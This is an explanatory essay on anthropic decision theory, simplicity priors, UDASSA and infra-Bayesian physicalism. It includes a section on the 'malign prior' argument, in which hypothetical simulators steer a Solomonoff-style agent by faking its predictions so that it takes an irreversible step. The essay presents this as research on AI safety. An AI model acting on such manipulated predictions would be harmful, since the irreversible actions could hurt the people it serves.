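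For agents that are not identical, Armstrong relies on "self-confirming linkings". A linking is a restriction on the decisions two agents can jointly make, such as "we will both choose the same". It is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory acts on such a linking with any other agent that would do the same. If the agents prefer different linkings, they have to bargain, and Armstrong leaves that problem open.

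### The absent-minded driver

In Sleeping Beauty, a coin determines how many times the agent decides. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a case where the number depends on the agent's own choice. A driver leaving a bar has to take the second exit from the motorway to get home, which has a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, for a payoff of 1. He can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one.

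Always exiting earns 0, and always continuing earns 1. The driver can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p². This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Now he arrives at an exit. Under his plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two trips out of three, so it seems reasonable to give a probability of 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose he reconsiders p and assumes that he will use the new value from now on. His expected payoff appears to be

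3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

where 4 − 3p is what he can expect if he is already at the second exit. This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. The driver knew that he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed, but he now seems to have a reason to abandon his plan. If he kept revising until his policy and his beliefs agreed, he would continue with probability 4/9, and would earn only about 1.19 per trip.

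Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. In their view, the driver controls only his action at his current exit. He should take his behaviour at the other exit as given, even though he knows he will reason the same way there. If he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, then exiting now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4, or 8/5. Continuing now is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

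The earlier calculation went wrong by changing the policy while keeping a belief based on the old one. Updating the belief too is not enough. The probability of being at the first exit becomes 1/(1 + p), and the expected payoff becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at about p = 0.53. The numerator is exactly twice the plan's expected payoff, because every trip that earns anything passes through both intersections and is counted at each. Dividing by 1 + p, the expected number of intersections reached, then makes continuing look worse than it is.

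In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) remained unconvinced. They asked why a driver who changes his action now should assume that the change is no evidence of what he will do in the same circumstances later. They also thought the puzzle was strongest for a driver who cannot randomise. If he always continues, he is equally likely to be at either exit, so exiting now is worth 2 and continuing only 1. If he always exits, he must be at the first exit, where he should continue, since he would then exit at the second and get home. The method of Aumann and colleagues therefore rules out both policies, but a driver who plans in advance can still see that always continuing is better.

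### Which beliefs go with which decision theory?

The critics' disagreement about what the driver controls corresponds to a general division in decision theory. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it causes, while evidential decision theory judges it by what would probably be true if the agent took it. When Beauty buys a ticket, she does not cause her other self to buy one, but she gets excellent evidence that her other self does. An evidential Beauty therefore counts two purchases if the coin landed tails, and a causal Beauty counts one. The highest price she will pay for the ticket depends on both her beliefs and her decision theory:

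| | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer (SSA) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Thirder (SIA) | 2/3 | 4/5 |

The policy with the best total has a limit of 2/3. To reach that limit, Beauty must double the weight of tails exactly once. A causal thirder doubles it in the probabilities, and an evidential halfer doubles it in the payoffs. A causal halfer never doubles it, and an evidential thirder doubles it twice.

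Briggs proved a general version of this in 2010, and Conitzer explains it in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015). Let P(W) be the ordinary probability of a hypothesis W, N the number of awakenings it predicts, and X the net payoff of one bet if W is true. Causal thirders and evidential halfers both accept the bet when the sum of P(W) × N × X over all hypotheses is positive. If Beauty always has the same information when she wakes up, anyone who bets this way is safe from Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss.

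Causal halfers are vulnerable to a Dutch book by Hitchcock. On Sunday, Beauty is offered a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. At each awakening, she is offered another that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A causal halfer considers all of these bets fair, but taking them all loses 5 however the coin lands. An evidential halfer turns down the bets at awakening, because she expects that accepting would win 10 on heads but lose 20 on tails, when she wakes twice. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer position in this way, arguing that causal decision theory is unsuitable for the problem.

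The same pairing works for the driver. The belief that made him indifferent between exiting and continuing, 3/5, is the thirder's. A halfer would instead split each trip's probability equally among the exits it reaches, which gives the first exit a probability of 2/3. A causal driver with that belief would value continuing at 5/3 and exiting at only 4/3, so he would abandon the plan. An evidential driver with the halfer's belief values each policy at 4p − 3p², as he did in the bar.

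*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) treats the two pairings as alternatives to choosing the best policy in advance, but they are not always equivalent to it. Suppose two identical copies each press a button, and both get 2 if they both press left, 1 if they both press right and 0 if they press different buttons. A causal thirder who expects the other copy to press right will also press right, so pressing right is stable, even though a planner would choose left. A causal thirder can always settle on the best policy, but may settle on a worse one.

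*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends the causal pairing to Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds a smaller prize. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box. Causal decision theory normally recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed. But if the predictor works by running a copy of the agent, the agent might be that copy, and its choice might cause the box to be filled.

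Suppose the predictor is right 75 per cent of the time, because it tosses a fair coin to decide whether to run a copy of the agent or fill the box at random. A halfer gives a probability of 1/4 to being the predictor's copy, and a thirder gives 1/3. Let the smaller prize be $400,000. In advance, the policy of taking one box is worth $750,000 and the policy of taking both is worth $650,000. A causal thirder expects to gain about $67,000 by taking one box (1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000), and so follows the better policy. A causal halfer expects to lose $50,000 by taking one box, and so takes both. Cooper and colleagues extend this method to some predictors that don't literally run the agent. They also show that if a small change in the agent's policy can make the predictor's behaviour jump, there are cases where no reasonable anthropic rule leads a causal agent to the best policy.

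### A Dutch book against evidential Beauties

Briggs's proof covers only identical copies. Conitzer found a Dutch book that uses diverging copies who can still expect to reason alike. In it, Beauty wakes on Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember waking on Monday. One fair coin makes Monday's room white or black, and a second fair coin makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

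Before the experiment, Beauty can buy bet 1, which costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes up in a white or black room, she can buy bet 2, which costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. The four possibilities are equally likely:

| Monday, then Tuesday | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
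| All purchases of bet 2 | −24 | +18 | +18 | −24 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Bet 1 is favourable in advance, so Beauty buys it. When she wakes up in a white room, three possibilities remain, and halfers and thirders agree that each has a probability of 1/3. In two of them, she also wakes up in a black room. A causal Beauty expects bet 2 to pay 2/3 × 33, or 22, and won't pay 24 for it. An evidential Beauty reasons that if she buys here, she also buys in the black room. She expects to gain 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24, or 4, so she buys and is certain to lose money on the two bets combined.

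She mistakenly counts the purchases in black rooms only where they help her. Seeing a white room has ruled out the fourth possibility, black then grey, the one where buying in a black room loses money. Someone choosing a policy in advance would include all four columns and find that buying bet 2 in both colours loses 3 on average. Buying it only in white rooms loses 1.5, so the best policy is never to buy it.

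An evidential Beauty could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, since Beauty might know, from a brain scan for example, that the colour of a room has no influence on her decisions. He also shows that the loss does not depend on amnesia, since the same bets cause a loss for two psychological twins who wake up in separate rooms and share a bank account. He blames the loss on evidential decision theory and not on the halfer's beliefs, since halfers and thirders have the same beliefs in this example. But the halfer's defence against Hitchcock relied on evidential decision theory, so the loss weakens that defence.

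The case for thirders is also incomplete. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) reports that Dutch book arguments generally favour thirders, but it also discusses a game designed by Shaw. He argues that, under either decision theory, a thirder chooses wrongly in this game and a halfer chooses correctly.

### Updateless decision theory

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) makes every decision as a planner would, using its prior to find the best policy and then doing what that policy prescribes for the history it has observed. Suppose Beauty values her total winnings, and the experimenters tell her when it is Monday and offer the ticket only then. Her policy covers one purchase whether the coin landed heads or tails, so she pays up to 1/2. If they tell her nothing and offer the ticket at every awakening, she pays up to 2/3. A causal thirder would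 pay the same prices, but Beauty reaches them without calculating the probability of tails after waking up.

Wei Dai's *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes the world as a short program. The program runs the driver's decision procedure at the first exit and assigns a payoff of 0 if the output is "exit". Otherwise it runs the procedure again and assigns 4 for "exit" and 1 for "continue". Each run receives its own random input, so the procedure can randomise. An updateless driver looks for the procedure with the highest average payoff, without using the probability of being at the first exit. That procedure exits on one third of the inputs.

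In the comments on the post, one participant objected that UDT is unsatisfying as an account of belief for this reason. UDT also requires a description of the world that already marks every place where the agent's decision procedure runs. Marking these places is easy in a puzzle with two exits, but a hypothesis about particles and fields doesn't identify them.

Armstrong describes anthropic decision theory as UDT applied to anthropic problems. The theory works in some infinite universes where SIA and SSA fail, because an agent with bounded utilities can compare policies without dividing one infinite number of observers by another.

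### Does this only move the disagreement into values?

Halfers and thirders disagree about the probability that a coin landed heads, whereas Armstrong's agents agree about the coin but disagree about whether to value totals or averages, and about what it means to be selfish. Someone who wants to know how likely humanity is to die out soon may feel that this doesn't answer their question, because whether they are an average utilitarian seems irrelevant to that probability.

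Armstrong replies that the values were part of the problem from the start. Hitchcock's Dutch book guarantees a loss only if Beauty adds Monday's money to Tuesday's. Without a rule for combining the two, she can't work out what to pay for a ticket, whether her credence is 1/2 or 1/3.

A similar reply applies even if Beauty only wants to hold accurate beliefs. Suppose she states a probability q for heads at each awakening, and her error is (1 − q)² if the coin landed heads and q² if it landed tails. To minimise her expected total error she should say 1/3, because tails gives her two chances to be wrong. To minimise her expected average error she should say 1/2. She has to decide how to combine errors from two awakenings, just as she had to decide how to combine winnings. A thirder can still argue that 1/3 is the better answer, on the grounds that every awakening is a separate occasion for believing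 something and each error should count in full. But the facts about the coin don't establish that claim, so the thirder needs a separate argument for it.

The reply is less convincing for selfish agents. Whether a physically or psychologically selfish person buys the ticket at 0.60 depends on whether she cares about a world where the machine made the other person instead of her. This is close to the question of which copy she is, which the theory was meant to avoid. Armstrong thinks preferences should come first and that a useful notion of personal identity can be inferred from them. He concedes that selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents that can change their definition of it will have a motive to do so.

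## What does it cost to say where the agent is?

A theory about particles and fields doesn't specify where the agent is, so anyone using it to predict what a particular camera will show must also specify where the camera is and how it works. If an agent prefers simple hypotheses, the length of this extra description affects which hypotheses it believes.

### The simplicity prior

The usual way to make "simple" precise comes from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of prediction. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* explains that the method starts with a mixture of all computable probability distributions and updates it as data arrive. Each distribution corresponds to a program for some fixed universal computer, and a program L bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Programs must mark their own ends so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps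 the weights from adding up to more than 1.

Suppose that "toss a fair coin for each digit" takes 5 bits to describe and "alternate between 0 and 1" takes 12. The coin hypothesis then starts with 128 times the weight of the alternating hypothesis. If the digits are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, the coin hypothesis gives each one a probability of 1/2 and the alternating hypothesis gives it a probability of 1, so each digit halves the ratio. The two hypotheses have equal weight after seven digits, and after 17 the alternating hypothesis has 1,024 times the weight of the coin hypothesis. Each bit of evidence makes up for one bit of description, so someone who uses the simplicity prior to predict data from an L-bit program will make at most about L bits' worth of errors, however long the data continue.

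The choice of universal computer changes the length of any program by at most a fixed number of bits. This change hardly matters when the data can separate two hypotheses, but it can determine which is favored when both have fitted all the data so far.

### Laws and bridge rules

A Cartesian agent's hypotheses must predict its observations, so the laws of physics alone are not a complete hypothesis. They also need a bridge rule, which translates the physical state of the universe into the pixels of the agent's camera, and the signals sent to its robot arm into changes in that state. The rule needs about 80 bits just to pick one planet out of 10²⁴ equally accessible ones. It must also locate the robot on the planet and the sensor in the robot, and specify the order in which to read the pixels.

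Kosoy and Appel think that a bridge rule probably takes more bits than the laws themselves, though far fewer than a full description of the state of the universe. Nobody has measured either. With invented numbers, two theories that fit the data equally well might compare like this:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 400 bits | 500 bits |
| Bridge rule | 1,000 bits | 850 bits |
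| Total | 1,400 bits | 1,350 bits |

A physicist who looks only at the laws will favour theory 1 by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. The Cartesian agent favours theory 2 by 2⁵⁰ to 1, only because theory 2 uses variables that make cameras easier to describe. Kosoy and Appel object that people adopt a simplicity prior because they expect the world to follow simple laws, and most of the penalty here is unrelated to the laws. They add that such an agent initially finds it about as plausible that it is a random clump of dust in outer space as that it is a robot, because the bridge rules for the two are about equally long.

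One reply is that the error bound makes this harmless. A thousand extra bits of bridge rule add at most about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes, and a camera could supply that many bits in moments. Kosoy and Appel answer that extra bits can slow practical learning methods much more than this suggests. For one standard method, the time needed for a known guarantee to hold grows with the square of the agent's initial uncertainty in bits, so tripling the bits multiplies the time by nine. Trial and error can take even longer. A six-digit password contains only about 20 bits, but an agent that learns only that each wrong guess was wrong may need a million attempts. These examples show that extra bits can greatly slow learning, but not that the bits of a bridge rule are as hard to learn as a password. A robot that sees its own arm move gets far more informative feedback than an agent guessing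 a password.

### The towel on the camera

Bridge rules also make some very strange hypotheses short to describe. In Kosoy and Appel's example, someone throws a towel over the camera, and every pixel turns black. Kosoy described to Filan a hypothesis in which ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and then the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, takes a new value. The agent's hypotheses are already about pixels, so "all pixels black" is a very short condition to add.

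If the condition and the new value take 10 bits to specify, the modified hypothesis starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of the ordinary one. If the camera has never gone dark before, both hypotheses have predicted every picture equally well, so the ratio is still 1/1,024 when the towel lands. In a description of the universe from outside, the condition would also have to pick out the camera among all the particles. If that takes another 1,000 bits, the ratio falls to 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰.

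Kosoy and Appel conclude that an agent like AIXI would be highly uncertain about what follows any event that is simple from its own point of view. One modification with a chance of one in a thousand would not make the agent highly uncertain, but there are many possible modifications, and their weights add up to a total that depends on the choice of universal computer. When the towel comes off and the room looks the same, the agent can discard most of these modifications, but it has to learn the same thing again the first time every pixel turns white.

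### UDASSA

Some people build an anthropic rule on the number of bits needed to locate an observer. The rule, called UDASSA, combines the universal distribution, another name for Solomonoff's prior, with the "absolute self-sampling assumption", which applies that prior directly to observer-moments. Wei Dai suggested the idea on a mailing list in the late 1990s and later gave it up. Hal Finney and Paul Christiano have written in support of it.

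UDASSA assigns a weight to each observer-moment using two programs. The first, of W bits, generates a world. The second, a locator of L bits, searches this world for one observer-moment and prints what the observer experiences. This observer-moment gets a weight of 2⁻⁽ᵂ⁺ᴸ⁾. The probability that you are in a given world is proportional to the total weight of its observer-moments that have exactly your evidence.

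Each world's prior, 2⁻ᵂ, is therefore multiplied by the sum of 2⁻ᴸ over everyone who might be you. If all the locators are equally long, the sum is proportional to the number of such observers, n, and UDASSA agrees with SIA. For example, two identical copies with 30-bit locators have a combined weight of 2 × 2⁻³⁰ = 2⁻²⁹, the same as one copy with a 29-bit locator. But if the shortest way to locate an observer is to list all N observers in some class and pick one, the choice takes log₂ N bits. Each observer who might be you then contributes 1/N, and the sum is n/N, as in SSA.

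Locators can also differ in length within one world. Suppose identical copies of you are in numbered rooms and the only difference between their locators is the room number, in a standard code that marks its own end:

| Room | Bits for the number | Weight of each room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 1/8 |
| 4 to 7 | 5 | 1/32 |
| 8 to 15 | 7 | 1/128 |

A second copy now adds only a quarter to the weight of its world instead of doubling it. The weights of infinitely many rooms add up to 1, and those of the first million to about 0.999999. UDASSA's main attraction is that it therefore gives a million copies almost the same weight as infinitely many, whereas SIA assigns probability 1 to the infinite world.

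Christiano also applied UDASSA to a puzzle about splitting a computer. Suppose a computer with wires two atoms thick runs a simulated person, and someone slices it lengthwise into two working computers with wires one atom thick. If the slicing turns one person into two, there should be a moment when that happens, but any choice of moment looks arbitrary. UDASSA doesn't require such a moment. Before the cut, one locator can point to the upper layer and another to the lower. After the cut, the same two locators point to the two computers, so the total weight stays the same.

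A person on a computer with thicker wires therefore has more weight. If the wires are a thousand layers thick instead of one, specifying the person's location takes about ten fewer bits. A simulated person who cared about their weight should pay to move to a thicker computer, even though they would feel no difference.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that the result about wires follows. The result assumes that the shortest locator points to atoms or to regions of space. If the locator instead chose from a list of computers, or of causal structures, the list would have one entry for the thick computer and two after the cut. Nobody knows which kind of locator is shortest, and the answer may depend on the universal computer. Carlsmith also argues that the shortest program for your experiences may not divide neatly into a world and a locator. He thinks people who apply UDASSA to a real problem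 are mostly guessing what it would recommend.

His other objection is that the differences in weight are hard to believe. Under the code above, someone who wakes once in room 1 and once in room 2, and can't tell the awakenings apart, should be 80 per cent confident each time that she is in room 1. She would therefore value a bet that wins $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2 at $10, accept it both times, and lose $40. Carlsmith doesn't see how a short number on the door could make it more likely that he is the person behind it. Some supporters treat the weights as measures of how much they care about each observer, but then they must care 64 times as much about the person in room 1 as about an identical person in room 10. A code whose lengths varied less would make these differences smaller, but it would also bring UDASSA closer to SIA and so to the presumptuous philosopher problem.

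### Simulations that make the agent easy to find

If the length of the description needed to locate an agent influences what it believes, somebody could try to shorten that description on purpose. Christiano argued in 2016 that this makes Solomonoff's prior "malign". The argument starts from the observation that very short programs can generate rich universes, a point that *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates with Conway's Game of Life. Some of these universes may produce intelligent beings, some of whom may want to influence other universes, including ones they can only imagine.

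Kosoy and Appel connect the argument to bridge rules. Suppose such beings work out what our agent's camera would show, and write the pictures into something that is easy to describe in their own physics, such as the spins of certain electrons. The program "run this universe and read those spins" is then a hypothesis about the agent's observations. With invented numbers again:

| | Ordinary hypothesis | Simulation hypothesis |
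|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 500 bits | 600 bits |
| Bridge rule | 1,000 bits | 200 bits |
| Total | 1,500 bits | 800 bits |

The simulation hypothesis has 2⁷⁰⁰ times the weight of the ordinary one, although its laws are more complicated. The simulators still have to find the camera among all the particles of our universe. But they do this inside their own universe as it runs, and a program's weight depends only on its length, not on how much computation it requires. Kosoy told Filan that even if the simulation hypothesis were only 100 bits shorter than the ordinary one, the agent would be practically certain it was in a simulation.

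As long as the simulators copy our universe faithfully, no observation counts against the hypothesis that the agent is in their simulation. They can make the simulation differ from our universe whenever they choose, and until then the agent expects whatever they have planned. They might plan for something terrible to happen unless the agent takes a certain irreversible step. If the agent takes that step, it never observes what would have happened otherwise, so it can't discover that the prediction of disaster was false.

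### Do the premises hold?

The argument needs a simple universe that produces intelligent life without being programmed to. Cole Wyeth points out in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) that if the program had to define intelligence, the ordinary hypothesis could use the same definition to find the agent and would not need the other universe. Life must also arise fairly early, because pointing to a very late time takes more bits. The beings must care a great deal about universes they can't reach, have enough computing power to simulate them, and perhaps coordinate with other simulators. Our universe must be computable, and the agent must be able to guess what the simulators want. Wyeth finds no logical error in the argument, but each condition lowers the weight of the universes that meet them all.

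There are also too few short programs to give every target its own simulator. At most 2⁸⁰⁰ programs can have 800 bits or fewer, and there may be as many as 2¹⁵⁰⁰ ordinary hypotheses of 1,500 bits. If every simulator served a single target, only one target in 2⁷⁰⁰ could have its own. In *Summary of the Acausal Attack Issue for AIXI* (2021), Appel replies that simulators would favor agents that rely on this prior and will shape the future of their universe, since these are unusually worth influencing. A commenter on his post adds that simulators needn't choose targets in advance, because they could read an agent's past observations as input, infer which universe these came from, and respond accordingly. One short program could then cover many targets, though only those whose physics the simulators have the resources to compute.

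Wyeth quotes a version by Wei Dai that does not depend on bridge rules. Dai supposes that the simulators' universe has the same laws as ours and contains a trillion physical reconstructions of our planet. If each reconstruction is about as easy to point to as the real planet, together they have about a trillion times its weight, an advantage of about 40 bits. But the weights of all the locators in one universe can't add up to more than 1, so Dai's premise requires the reconstructions to occupy a far larger share of the simulators' universe, measured by ease of description, than our planet does of ours.

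Each moment at which the simulators might have interfered but didn't is also evidence against them. Wyeth argues that moments important enough to be easy to describe must eventually become rare, so the agent should learn in the end that nobody is interfering. He admits that this could take many years.

### Is this a fault in the prior?

Wyeth used to think there was nothing to fix, because if the best available way of weighing hypotheses gives simulators serious weight, then perhaps we should too, and it is a mistake to call this an attack. He changed his mind because Solomonoff's method gives no special weight to the possibility that a computer is running it. We know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, but this assumption isn't built into the method. Its own position inside a robot therefore looks like an enormous coincidence under the method, which could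 be explained by a universe built by minds with an interest in it. Wyeth compares this to arguing that God must exist because you were so unlikely to be a thinking being instead of a rock. He still guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

One commenter on Wyeth's post still expects the simulation argument to fail once somebody formalises it, and prefers to reason about a finite version of the method, which considers only programs below a certain length and running time. The error bound still holds for this version. An opponent replied that the bound limits the total error but not when the errors happen, so a program with goals of its own could predict perfectly for years and then make one false prediction when it matters most. Both are right about the bound, which guarantees good predictions overall but doesn't rule out the single false one that the simulation argument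 requires. The opponent also noted that a limit on running time would probably exclude a full simulation of our own universe, so the finite method would have to rely on approximations.

In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist makes a different objection. The simulators are one item in a collection that a search process examines, and one item can't usually reason about the whole search well enough to steer it. One reply compares the simulators to ten experts advising a government, any of whom might guess how the government will decide whom to trust. The comparison is imperfect because an expert can understand a government, but no program can compute Solomonoff's prior, so beings in a computable universe would have to influence it through approximations. Another reply concludes that the hypothetical is confused until someone explains how the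 agent has access to an uncomputable prior, or what it uses instead.

### Removing the cost of the bridge rule

Kosoy and Appel remove the bridge rule, which IBP doesn't need because the agent searches for its own program instead. In the example above, the ordinary hypothesis then takes 500 bits and the simulation 600, so the ordinary one is 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely. With other numbers the simulation could still be more likely, and Kosoy and Appel claim only that simulation hypotheses would no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one. They expect this to be enough for a "consensus" method, in which the agent acts on what all its leading hypotheses agree about. That method can work only if the true hypothesis is among the leading ones, which it would never be at odds of 2⁷⁰⁰ to 1 against. They had not yet proved that agents of this kind learn faster. Dai's version of the argument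 also still applies after the change unless, as Kosoy believes, identical copies add nothing to a hypothesis.

Kosoy and Appel argue that a Cartesian agent shouldn't be expected to discover IBP's way of weighing hypotheses by itself, even though Solomonoff's prior includes every computable way for a fixed number of extra bits. They say those bits must include the agent's own source code, since IBP looks for the agent's program in the world. A highly intelligent agent has a long source code by this measure, and AIXI, which no computer can run, has no finite code at all. Translating the Cartesian picture into IBP also uses the source code, so the same obstacle exists in the other direction. Kosoy told Filan that she was still a little confused about this point. A Cartesian agent with access to a powerful enough computer might be able to refer to a short version of its own program, and could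 then arrive at the physicalist view without anyone having built it in.

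## How can an agent find itself in a universe described from outside?

A hypothesis in IBP contains no bridge rule, so the agent gets predictions from it by searching the described universe for its own program. If the universe runs the program on a picture of a red room, the agent can expect to see a red room. The search requires an exact definition of "the universe runs this program", and much of the mathematics in IBP is used to construct that definition.

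### Beliefs about physics and about programs

Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that an agent could have a mathematical description that picks out its universe exactly and still be unsure of most of what follows from it. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this uncertainty, because an ideal Bayesian reasoner knows all the consequences of its beliefs. A physicalist hypothesis therefore covers what programs output as well as what the physical world is like.

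The physical part is a set of possible states, written Φ. Each hypothesis has its own set, so one can describe particles and another quantum fields, and a single "state" can be the whole history of a universe. The other part is a set of computational universes, written Γ. Each one assigns an output to every program on a fixed, finite list. If the list has three programs that each output 0 or 1, there are 2³, or 8, computational universes. Only one is correct, and the agent may not know which. Some programs never finish, so they have no output. Kosoy told Filan that giving them an imaginary one does no harm, because the agent will never see evidence for or against it.

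The hypothesis, written Θ, is a set of joint beliefs about Γ and Φ, because the agent has Knightian uncertainty. Its members are "contributions", which are like probability distributions except that their total may be less than 1. The set contains every mixture of its members and every contribution that is smaller than one of them everywhere. The agent judges the set by its worst member, and any missing probability adds nothing to the loss.

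The agent needs joint beliefs about programs and the physical world because the link between the two shows which programs are running. Suppose an agent starts a program on its computer. It doesn't know what the program will output or what number will appear on the screen, but it is confident that the two will match. Kosoy and Appel call such a link "entanglement". Without it, the agent could not learn anything about a program from physical facts.

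### When does the universe run a program?

In IBP, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different if the program had a different output. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the only physical fact is whether a lamp is on. The agent has no idea what the program outputs, but its hypothesis gives the chances for the lamp in each case:

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| If the output is 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
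| If the output is 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The total variation distance between the first two rows is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, which is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability of the program being unrealised is at most 1 minus this distance, which is 0.4 here. The bottom row also adds up to 0.4, because it measures the overlap between the two distributions. The universe would certainly run the program if the distributions had no overlap, but might not run it at all if they were identical.

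One mechanism that fits the table ignores the program with probability 0.4, in which case it turns the lamp on with probability 0.75. With probability 0.6 it reads the output and turns the lamp on for 0 and off for 1. The lamp is then on with probability 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 if the output is 0, and 0.3 if it is 1. No mechanism that ignores the program more often can fit the table. But a mechanism that always reads the output and then sets the lamp partly at random can also fit it, so 0.4 is only an upper limit on the probability that the program is ignored.

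The bridge transform applies the same idea to any number of programs. It describes each possibility as a triple (y, α, x), where y is the correct computational universe and x is the physical state. The new item, α, is the set of computational universes that the physical state leaves open. A program is a realised computation if all the members of α give it the same output.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the example of multiplying 7 by 9. If the answer is 16 in one member of α and 42 in another, nothing physical can depend on the answer. This means nobody has entered the multiplication into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. There are also intermediate cases, such as a physical state that shows that two programs have the same output without showing what it is. In that case, α would contain the computational universes in which the two programs agree.

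The formal definition of the transform, written Br(Θ), has two conditions. A contribution θ over the triples belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if:

1. θ gives weight only to triples in which y is a member of α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, pr χ (s × id)∗θ ∈ Θ.

The second condition is easiest to read from right to left. The operation (s × id)∗ replaces y with s(y) in every triple and leaves α and x unchanged. Then χ deletes the triples whose new outputs are not in α, and pr drops α, leaving only outputs and physical states. The result must be a member of the original hypothesis. This means that if we change the outputs of programs in any way that the physical state leaves open, the hypothesis must allow the result.

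In the lamp example, suppose someone claims that the output is 0 and that the universe never runs the program. Then α is {0, 1} in every triple, and the lamp is on with probability 0.9. Let s turn every output into 1. Both outputs are in α, so χ deletes nothing, and the resulting probability that the output is 1 and the lamp is on is 0.9. Under the hypothesis, this probability is at most 0.3, so the claim fails.

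Now suppose there are three cases: the program is realised and the lamp is on, with probability 0.6; the program is unrealised and the lamp is on, with probability 0.3; and the program is unrealised and the lamp is off, with probability 0.1. In the realised case α is {0}, so changing the output to 1 makes χ delete it. The remaining probabilities, 0.3 and 0.1, are within the second row's limits of 0.3 and 0.7, so the claim passes. They add up to only 0.4, which shows why the theory needs contributions that add up to less than 1.

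In this sense, a universe can run a program without executing it step by step. A 7-by-9 grid of 63 objects counts as computing 7 × 9, although no machine did the multiplication. Likewise, if somebody proves what the agent would do in a red room and acts on the proof, the universe counts as running the agent on that input, because the physical world depends on the output of the agent's program.

### Why one probability distribution is not enough

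The transform gives useless answers if a hypothesis is a single probability distribution. Suppose the agent gives each output of the program a probability of 1/2, and the lamp has nothing to do with the program. The program should then count as possibly unrealised. But if it were unrealised, we could change every output to 0, which would give 0 a probability of 1. The hypothesis gives it 1/2, so the second condition fails. The only candidates that pass with a total probability of 1 are those in which the universe always runs the program.

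If the hypothesis has Knightian uncertainty about the output, it also contains a distribution in which the output is certainly 0 and one in which it is certainly 1. Changing all the outputs then turns one distribution in the hypothesis into another, so the program can be unrealised with probability 1, as it should be.

A single distribution also distorts the comparison of actions. To evaluate an action, IBP keeps only the possibilities in which the agent's program outputs that action, without rescaling their probabilities. Suppose an agent assigns 90 per cent probability to moving its arm left, where its loss would be 0.2, and 10 per cent to moving it right, where its loss would be 0.5. Moving left then has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and moving right has 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The agent would move right just because it thought this unlikely. If it instead has complete Knightian uncertainty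 about its own action, then for each action the set contains a distribution that makes that action certain, and the two losses are 0.2 and 0.5.

A side effect of this choice is that if a hypothesis assigns probability 1 to a mathematical fact, every universe it describes counts as containing that fact, even one that consists only of gas. Whether a program is "running" therefore seems to depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent is part of the physical universe, so once it has learned a fact, the state of its memory depends on that fact. This reply works for universes that contain the agent, but it doesn't explain why a universe of gas should count as computing 2 + 2. They leave the question open and suggest looking for theorems on when two physicalist agents must agree about which programs are running.

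### Searching for the agent's program

Let G be the agent's program and G(h) its output on history h. The agent exists with history h if the universe runs G on h. In an example Kosoy gave Filan, an agent raises its left or right hand when it sees a red room. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts a red room, the agent compares the case where G(red) is "left" with the case where it is "right". If the physical universe differs between the two cases, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one.

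Suppose that there may also be a green room. The relevant programs are then G(red) and G(green), and there are four computational universes, LL, LR, RL and RR, with the action in the red room first. Each of them is also a policy. For an agent that goes left in both rooms, three universes compare as follows:

| Universe | Actions that the physical state shows | Largest possible α | Histories that must be realised |
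|---|---|---|---|
| Thin gas | None | LL, LR, RL, RR | None |
| One laboratory, with a red room | Red | LL, LR | Red |
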